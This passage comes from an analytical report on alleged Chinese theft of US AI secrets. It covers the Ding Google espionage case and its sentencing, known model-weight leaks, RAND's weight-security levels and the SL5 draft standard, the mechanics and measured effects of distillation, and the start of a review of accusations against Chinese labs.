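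An acquittal of this kind means that no rational jury could have found the intent proven beyond reasonable doubt on the evidence it heard. It does not prove that the intent was absent. Earlier accounts of the case are now out of date because the espionage convictions no longer stand. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) was accurate when it appeared in February, as was the Justice Department's claim in its press release that this was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

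### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, recommended zero to six months. Chhabria thought that too little for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son and that the case had already ended his career. Chhabria replied that a sentence without prison would not reflect the seriousness of the offence or the need to deter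 others.

The sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the size of the loss, so a range starting at zero suggests that the court did not attribute a large loss to Ding. The documents could still have been useful to a competitor. Google kept using its own copies and would lose money only if someone else built something with the information, so Google's calculated loss is a poor guide to what a Chinese company could have gained.

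On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding's later uploads came after that date. The department also said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital for a stake in the company.

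MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The agreement Ding signed in November 2023 partly supports the department's account, but it doesn't show that the money arrived. The sanctions rest on the department's own judgement, which no jury has tested, and the phrase "engaged in, or benefitted from" would cover a company that gained nothing.

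The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The appeals court can restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial if it decides that Chhabria was wrong to think that no reasonable jury could have reached it, a standard that The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes as demanding.

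### Whether anyone in China gained

Neither offence requires proof that the defendant used the secrets or passed them on, so prosecutors did not have to trace what happened to the files. A prosecutor told the jury in an opening statement that Ding had offered Google's secrets to China, but the superseding indictment names nobody who received a document. Fondo's statement that Ding never transferred them is a lawyer's argument that no court has had to rule on. Ding had the opportunity to transfer them, since he spent about five months in China in the middle of the uploads, working with people who wanted to build what the documents described.

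Zhisuan seems to have come to very little. The indictments describe it as a start-up that proposed to build a platform, and Ding's lawyers told the court before sentencing that it was defunct. The FBI seized his devices less than seven weeks after the Beijing pitch. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the acquittal order, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. After the sanctions, China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, but it would have said so even if that were false.

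The case is therefore good evidence that an insider could get valuable material out of Google, but it reveals little about how many months such thefts have taken off the US lead. That depends on whether a company with enough chips and engineers received the designs and built something with them, and nobody has publicly shown that one did. Ding, a lone founder with a failed start-up, was badly placed to use them. A state that had recruited an engineer with the same access could have sent the files to a large chip designer or cloud company, which would have had far more use for them and no reason to pitch them to strangers.

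## Have model weights or training secrets been stolen?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a Chinese actor stole the weights of a US frontier model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by anyone as of December 2025. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article from autumn 2026, said that few such thefts are known but named none. Other secrets have leaked from American AI companies in several cases besides Ding's, but none of those cases has an established link to China.

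### Leaks, break-ins and a departing engineer

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and the leak could not be undone. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. The arguable case is a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both models leaked through outsiders the developers had trusted with them, which may be why the 2026 report doesn't count the leaks as thefts. Chinese developers could download LLaMA too, but nobody has publicly tied either leak to China.

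The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company has been able to check that belief. After the break-in, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China.

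In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in a federal court in California. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models in July, around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI, and that he later admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The case concerned a move between two American companies, not a transfer to China. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. The judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because it included too few allegations about OpenAI's own conduct.

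In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine software update. The company blamed human error and said no customer data was involved. Copies spread within hours, so Chinese developers could read the code without stealing anything. This gave them access to the software around the model, which affects how well the model works on long tasks, but not to the model itself.

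The clearest public link between Chinese hackers and an American AI lab is a failed phishing attempt against OpenAI. The company reported in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees personalised emails carrying malicious software, and that its defences stopped the emails before they reached work accounts. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites the episode as proof that Chinese hackers already target American AI developers. It is good evidence of that, though the paper calls the group Diplomatic Specter, while OpenAI's report called it SweetSpecter.

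Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, and gave this paper as testimony to the House select committee on China. He also told the committee that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. His source is an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and he gives no example. It's hard to give this claim much weight, partly because he said in the same testimony that Chinese intelligence officers prompted Ding's thefts, and the trial judge later found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

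### Why the lack of a public case is weak evidence

The public learns of a theft only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it. According to RAND, attackers of the kind states employ usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

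Companies also have reasons to keep thefts quiet. An announcement would worry customers and investors, invite regulation and reveal to the thief what the company had detected. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the forum breach, and reporters broke the news more than a year later. Some companies do disclose thefts. Google voluntarily announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had taken some of its intellectual property, in a campaign against many American firms known as Operation Aurora.

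In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies answered, but Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither answer was open enough. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to disclose every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and the defences they had in place. The companies did not immediately comment, Alper reported. Full answers would be the best evidence yet, although they could cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed.

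How much the absence of public reports should count against a theft depends on how likely a theft would have been to come out. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent estimate that China has stolen a set of frontier weights. If a theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to about 47 percent. If the chance were 80 percent, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but what RAND's interviewees said about state attacks suggests a chance nearer the low end.

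One other piece of indirect evidence points mildly the other way. American companies accuse several Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A lab that had the weights of those models could produce the answers itself, so the accused labs probably don't have the latest weights. A Chinese intelligence service could still hold a copy, which it might keep from commercial labs to protect the secret.

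### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well a lab could resist theft mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five classes by the money, skill and infrastructure behind an operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the matching class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 should also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

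| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
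| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a fully isolated network; eight independent layers of defence |

SL3 is meant to stop ordinary thieves who work for the lab, and SL5 is meant to stop a state that badly wants the weights. The claim that labs must harden themselves against China therefore concerns the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, which the experts disagreed about most. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also disagreed about staff access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access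 to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND also hedges its definitions. An SL4 system "can likely" defeat its attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 the researchers judged that SL5 was not then achievable. They thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies. They did not offer the lists as a standard for audits, so a company that says it is at a given level is reporting its own judgement.

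### Where the labs place themselves

No leading American lab publicly claims to meet SL4 or SL5 across its whole operation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to security against criminals and insiders, while others make no public commitment about which attackers they can stop.

Anthropic has been among the more specific companies about its security. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, and in February 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same standard. Anthropic's levels are numbered differently from RAND's. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees who might steal weights. When Anthropic introduced the standard, it did not cover sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, or the most advanced attackers. A planned Chinese theft would use these kinds of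 attackers.

In August 2025, about a week before it sued Li for copying files, xAI published a framework saying its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. These are targets, and the framework does not report which level Google has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires stronger security as models become more dangerous, but it does not use RAND's levels.

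Outsiders therefore have to estimate the labs' security levels. Lisa Thiergart, who leads an industry effort to reach SL5, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that nobody publicly states what level the labs have reached. She also said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to end this practice. She did not name a lab. A lab where this was true would fail RAND's requirements for the second level, however much it had spent on other security measures.

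Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, includes about 100 technical specialists, some of them security engineers from frontier labs. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. It acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, who don't necessarily endorse the draft. Still, people who know the labs' defences probably wouldn't spend months planning for SL5 if their companies already had it.

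The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and can work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Some of the protections it requires are not yet available as products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the security of the computer around them to isolate their memory, and Nvidia does not claim to protect them against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government powers.

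Timing is also a problem. The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules hold, the defences would be ready at about the same time as the model that most needs them, and any delay in the defences would leave that model exposed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to get the defences ready sooner. He was also the lead author of RAND's weights report, so his call for urgency isn't independent confirmation of that report's view of the threat. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

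### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

Because a frontier model's weights are so large, copying them is easier to notice, and a lab can also slow the copying down. The SL5 draft would have labs keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and physically limit how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to hold even if every other defence fails. At ten kilobytes a second, copying out one terabyte would take more than three years. A lab can also let most of its staff use a model without letting them read the weights file, because people rarely need a copy of a model to run or test it.

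The limit could interfere with training one model across several sites, which labs increasingly want to do and which means moving huge amounts of data between them. Under the draft, any data over the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible. RAND's interviewees were divided on limits of this kind. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limit might also offer less protection against a thief willing to settle for a compressed copy of the model, which is smaller and somewhat less capable.

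None of this does much to protect algorithmic insights. Ten pages of notes, perhaps 30 kilobytes, would pass the same limit in three seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. Many people also need to know an insight to do their jobs, because engineers have to turn a training method into code. Rivals can sometimes infer an insight from the product alone. Once OpenAI had sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, competitors knew that the approach worked, even if they didn't know how OpenAI had trained it.

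Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build a parallel scale of five insight security levels, aimed at the same five classes of attacker. The scale relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which limits each employee to the secrets her work requires. At the second level, staff informally keep sensitive results within the relevant team. At the third, the lab labels its secrets formally, controls access by compartment and bans personal devices from AI research. The fourth adds restrictions on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and planted false information that reveals who leaked it. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the secrets remotely, and staff may have to live on site.

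These measures would stop some leaks that no bandwidth limit can, but they hinder research, which often advances by combining ideas from different teams. The experts in the study mostly accepted that strong measures were necessary against states and that they would be burdensome. They disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets justified the burden. A lab can, for instance, protect its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second, which would defend it well against a hacker copying its model but poorly against a rival recruiting its staff.

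Which gap matters more depends on the thief. Stolen weights are more useful to a thief who wants a working model immediately, and stolen insights to one who can train its own models, as several Chinese companies can. These companies would also find an insight easier to hide than a stolen model, because a method that appears in a Chinese lab's next release might have come from a spy, a new employee or the lab's own research.

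## How does distillation pass on a capability, and how much of it?

How much a student model gains from distillation depends on what the teacher's answers contain and on the student's earlier training. In published experiments, training on answers that include reasoning steps has substantially improved students' mathematical skill, sometimes with about a thousand examples. It has passed on little factual knowledge, and the developer still needs a strong base model.

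### Matching the teacher's probabilities

According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026), Rich Caruana's team found in 2006 that a small model could learn from labels produced by a larger one. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google developed the method now called distillation, based on the observation that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers also carry information. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. A student model that copies all of these probabilities learns more from each example than one that sees only the correct token.

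The conversion uses a number called the temperature, T. If the teacher gives word i the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, which makes the less likely words count for more in the lesson. The student's probabilities qᵢ come from its own scores in the same way, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

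L = α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − (1 − α) · ln q*

The sum measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's at the chosen temperature. The last term penalises the student for giving a low probability, q*, to the correct word at T = 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A higher temperature weakens the sum's effect on the student by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies the sum by T² to compensate.

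Suppose a sentence in the training text reads "She poured milk into her coffee", and only "coffee", "tea" or "shoe" could end it. The teacher scores these words 5, 3 and 1. Student A scores them 4, 2 and 1, and student B scores them 4, 1 and 2.

| Word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student A, T = 2 | Student B, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 86.7% | 66.5% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| tea | 11.7% | 24.5% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
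| shoe | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 23.1% |

At T = 1 both students give "coffee" a probability of 84 percent, so training on the correct word alone penalises each by 0.17. Comparing them with the teacher at T = 2, including the factor T², penalises A by 0.05 and B by 0.36. This comparison corrects B for rating "shoe" as more likely than "tea", which training on the correct word alone could not do.

Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the examples used to train a student model to recognise handwritten digits. Once they had corrected the student's bias against a digit it had never seen, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had shown which of them looked a little like a 3. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the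 student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, provided both models started from the same initial weights. A Chinese lab's model and Claude did not, so the theorem does not assure that the student will learn anything beyond what the text itself shows.

Chinese labs use classical distillation on their own models, which requires no American teacher model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field from one base model, then trained a single model, DeepSeek-V4, to match the experts' probabilities.

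### What a paying customer can do

A company that sells access to a model usually returns text sampled from the model's probability distribution. Some services have also shown the probabilities of a few of the most likely words, but not the full distribution. If a customer asked the teacher to finish the milk sentence 1,000 times, it would write coffee about 867 times, tea 117 times and shoe 16 times. A student trained on all those answers would move towards the same probabilities, but the customer would have paid for 1,000 answers to learn what they could have read directly from the full distribution. The blog post *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls training on text "technically almost unrelated" to Hinton's method. Training on text has the same target, but each example carries much less information.

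The cheapest approach is to fine-tune the student model on questions paired with the teacher model's answers. Training on the teacher's hidden reasoning traces works better, and American providers accuse several Chinese labs of extracting them.

A teacher can also help with the student's reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes how a developer can have a strong model grade answers and explain the grades, or help produce the tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers and generate training material.

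Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, doubts that grading by American models adds much. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest of them are too expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning and that their grades are unreliable. He writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the 150,000 exchanges (requests with their replies) that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, some of which were for grading, are "only scratching the surface" of what training a language model takes.

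### Style and ability

Early evidence suggested that imitating a model's answers passed on little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the outputs rated the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT, but the imitations closed little or none of the gap on tests of knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The largest imitation barely improved when its training set grew from 25 million to 150 million tokens. It had copied ChatGPT's confident manner but not the ability behind it. The researchers concluded that starting from a better base model would help more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

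By 2024 base models had improved a great deal, and the best teacher models had begun to reason at length. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics and fine-tuned it on 10,750 examples taken from the answers of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so the team worked from the answers o1 showed its users. The fine-tuned model outscored o1-preview, the early version of o1, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school pupils, though it already had much of the mathematical ability it needed before the fine-tuning.

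In the s1 experiment (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested how few examples are enough. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces, mostly from a Google Gemini model, and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and of good quality. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on the 30 AIME questions of 2024 from 8 to 15. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 11, and training on all 59,000 gave 16. The difference between 15 and 16 isn't meaningful on such a small test, so the selected questions worked about as well as a set 59 times larger.

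DeepSeek ran a far bigger version with its own R1 as the teacher. It used about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them with reasoning, to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent on the same AIME questions, against 79.8 percent for R1, a model about twenty times larger. DeepSeek also tried plain reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* notes that distillation beat this by 25 points with a fraction of the compute. The gap between student and teacher was wider on tests of programming and advanced science.

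Some of these gains probably come from ability the student already had. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and three commercial teacher models.

| What the student trained on | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
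| Gemini's traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The jump on the school problems is large, but Meta reported 77.7 percent on that test for its own instruction-tuned version of the same model. The base model could therefore already do most of the arithmetic but hadn't learned to set out an answer. On the harder problems, where it had less to draw on, the traces added one to five points over plain answers.

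### Distillation as a head start

Most of these experiments stopped after fine-tuning, but a lab that wanted a leading model would keep training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same mathematics questions, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the main teacher. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student but one, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was one of the strongest reasoning models of its day, however, while the Qwen teacher was not much larger than some of its students, so there was less to copy.

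Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to test this only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They explain the result using pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning improved success on the first attempt more, while distillation improved success over many attempts more. Copying a teacher makes the student try more kinds of solution, some of them wrong, and reinforcement learning then rewards the ones that work.

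Distilling before reinforcement learning matters because reinforcement learning cannot reward a solution that the model never finds. If distillation raises the student's chance of solving a hard problem from zero to 2 percent per attempt, its accuracy hardly changes. But in 100 attempts it now has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and reinforcement learning can build on that success.

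OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a test of how much a student model gains from a teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One group was trained on the exact reasoning traces, and the other on what customers see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the first group usually did better at cybersecurity after fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only with the most compute tested per answer, and the second group did better with less. OpenAI presents this as support for hiding the traces. The results also suggest that a lab with a good reinforcement-learning programme gets much of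 the benefit from what any customer can see.

In newer methods, known as on-policy distillation, the student attempts a task first and then learns from the teacher's assessment of the attempt. This gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get by imitating the teacher's flawless solutions. Alibaba's report on Qwen3, an open-weight model, gave scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions of 74.4 percent for on-policy distillation and 55.0 percent for the ordinary kind. On-policy distillation used about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning. Alibaba used its own teacher model and could see all of the teacher's output probabilities.

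An outsider with access only to a model's text can get some of the same advantage. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), student models learned long tasks by consulting a stronger model and were then tested without it. Students trained with the full method scored 59.8 percent on average, compared with 55.4 percent for those that only imitated the stronger model's replies.

### What carries over to new tasks

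A student model learns the kind of reasoning it has seen, and whether it can use that reasoning on a new task depends partly on how similar the task is to its training data. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team trained their model only on mathematics, yet it improved at open-ended questions and became less inclined to agree with a user's mistakes. It did not get better at recalling facts.

Facts seem to be the hardest thing to pass on unless the training data covers the subject. The same blog post cites a June 2025 study in which a model distilled from R1 scored 14.7 percent lower on medical questions than the Qwen base model. Reasoning practice had not taught the model any medicine and may have displaced some of what it knew.

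Models trained on worked examples also struggle when a task's rules change. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on a game of combining four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as ten in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Across this and a navigation task, models trained by reinforcement learning gained between 3.5 and 11 points under changed rules, while those trained on worked examples lost up to 79.5. These examples were much narrower than a million varied exchanges with a frontier model, so a lab distilling from such exchanges would presumably see smaller losses.

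*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports similarly uneven gains. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through text alone. The best method raised its scores on four sets of competition mathematics by 21 to 41 points, but on tests of science, health and instruction-following by less than two. The student already scored above 83 percent on two of those three tests, which left little room for improvement. The student also began in a mode without long reasoning, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from learning to work through problems step by step.

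*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the American company CTGT, raises a different doubt, about whether the teacher needs to be stronger than the student. CTGT trained American open-weight models on a Chinese model's answers to financial questions. The students improved at financial reasoning without picking up the teacher's censorship. A model trained on its own outputs scored the same. The study covered only one task, and CTGT sells models of this kind, but the result is a reason not to credit all of a student's improvement to its teacher.

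### Two percent of a pre-training run

The largest campaign Anthropic has reported probably yielded far less data than developers use to pre-train a large model. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is an assumption, they contain about 300 billion tokens. That is about 2 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot AI reported pre-training Kimi K2.

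The average exchange could be much longer, because in a long programming task the customer's software resends the earlier conversation with each request. At 20,000 tokens per exchange, the total would reach about a fifth of Kimi K2's pre-training data, though most of it would be repetition. If a typical task took 100 exchanges, the 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 million tasks, close to the million or so prompts that Lambert gives as the usual size of a fine-tuning set.

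A set of that size can matter because it includes the reasoning behind each answer, which most pre-training text leaves out. Fine-tuning on it changes how the model uses what it learned in pre-training. The 1,000 examples in s1 did this with less than a millionth as many tokens as Kimi K2's pre-training.

Training on a teacher's traces also lets the student's developer skip much of the reinforcement learning work and the failed experiments that came before it. To train R1 by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had a 671-billion-parameter model write 512 candidate answers at each of thousands of steps. Similarly, records of a model using software tools spare a lab from building simulated environments to generate its own.

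The student's developer still has to supply the compute. Training costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so adding 2 percent more data raises the cost by about 2 percent and doesn't make training on the rest any less expensive. A developer can avoid pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, but that saving comes from the published weights, and the student inherits that model's knowledge and gaps. Reinforcement learning after distillation adds further cost.

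### Full performance and wider gains

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation. Models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to a passage quoted by Defense One (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios called them "fragile foundations" and thought they let foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

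Anthropic's September 2026 report claims that a student model can gain skills in subjects that the harvested exchanges did not target. It says that Anthropic's own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected, and that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. The report gives no figures or method for these findings.

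Both claims can be true, since Kratsios was talking about how good a distilled model is and Anthropic about how many subjects the gains reach. The experiments support Kratsios on distillation alone. R1's best student stayed seven points below R1 on its strongest subject and further behind on others. But Javaheri and colleagues' tests of combined training suggest that a lab can surpass the teacher by adding its own reinforcement learning. Kratsios's remark about fragility fits the results with changed rules better than it fits a model that has had months of further training.

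Independent evidence gives some support to Anthropic's claim for nearby subjects. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that open models trained on a frontier model's harmless answers closed a substantial part of the gap between the two on related dangerous tasks. The open models probably had much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training and needed only better reasoning to use it. The medical result shows what can happen when that knowledge is missing. Anthropic's broader claim, that gains spread because nearly every task depends on general reasoning, is plausible for the large base models that Chinese labs now train, which know something about most subjects. But the claim also suits Anthropic, which wants governments to treat distillation as a security threat, and it would be easier to assess if Anthropic published the research.

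The students in these experiments mostly had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading Chinese models. No lab has published a comparison of models as large as the leading Chinese ones trained with and without an American teacher, so the best available guide is the judgement of people who train models. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because it provides the first set of good solutions. He says the lab then still has "A TON of work" to do to reach the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two leading Chinese models. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one may be easier to learn from. He thinks distillation contributed more to a finished model before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, and he expects its share to keep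 shrinking.

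## Which Chinese companies are accused of distilling US models, and how strong is the evidence?

US companies and agencies have publicly accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. There is good evidence that several of the eight collected the models' answers on a very large scale, although most of it is in logs that only the accusers can read. The evidence that they trained on those answers is weaker, and no accuser has published a measurement of how much any company's model improved.

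In the table, "US agencies" means the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, which issued a joint advisory in September 2026. All the counts come from Anthropic, the only accuser that has published totals for each company.

| Company | Accusers | Largest published count of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Anthropic, US agencies | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
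| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Anthropic, OpenAI, White House, US agencies | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, US agencies | 13 million, disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, Anthropic, US agencies | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai (GLM) | Anthropic, US agencies | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Anthropic | 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |
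| SenseTime | Anthropic | None |
| StepFun (Step) | US agencies | None |

The counts cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's exchanges came at about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's average over the three months.

### The accusations in order

OpenAI made the first accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It alleged that DeepSeek had copied an OpenAI model to build R1, but published no evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their 2025 article in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the training data for R1's base model included AI-generated text from the web.

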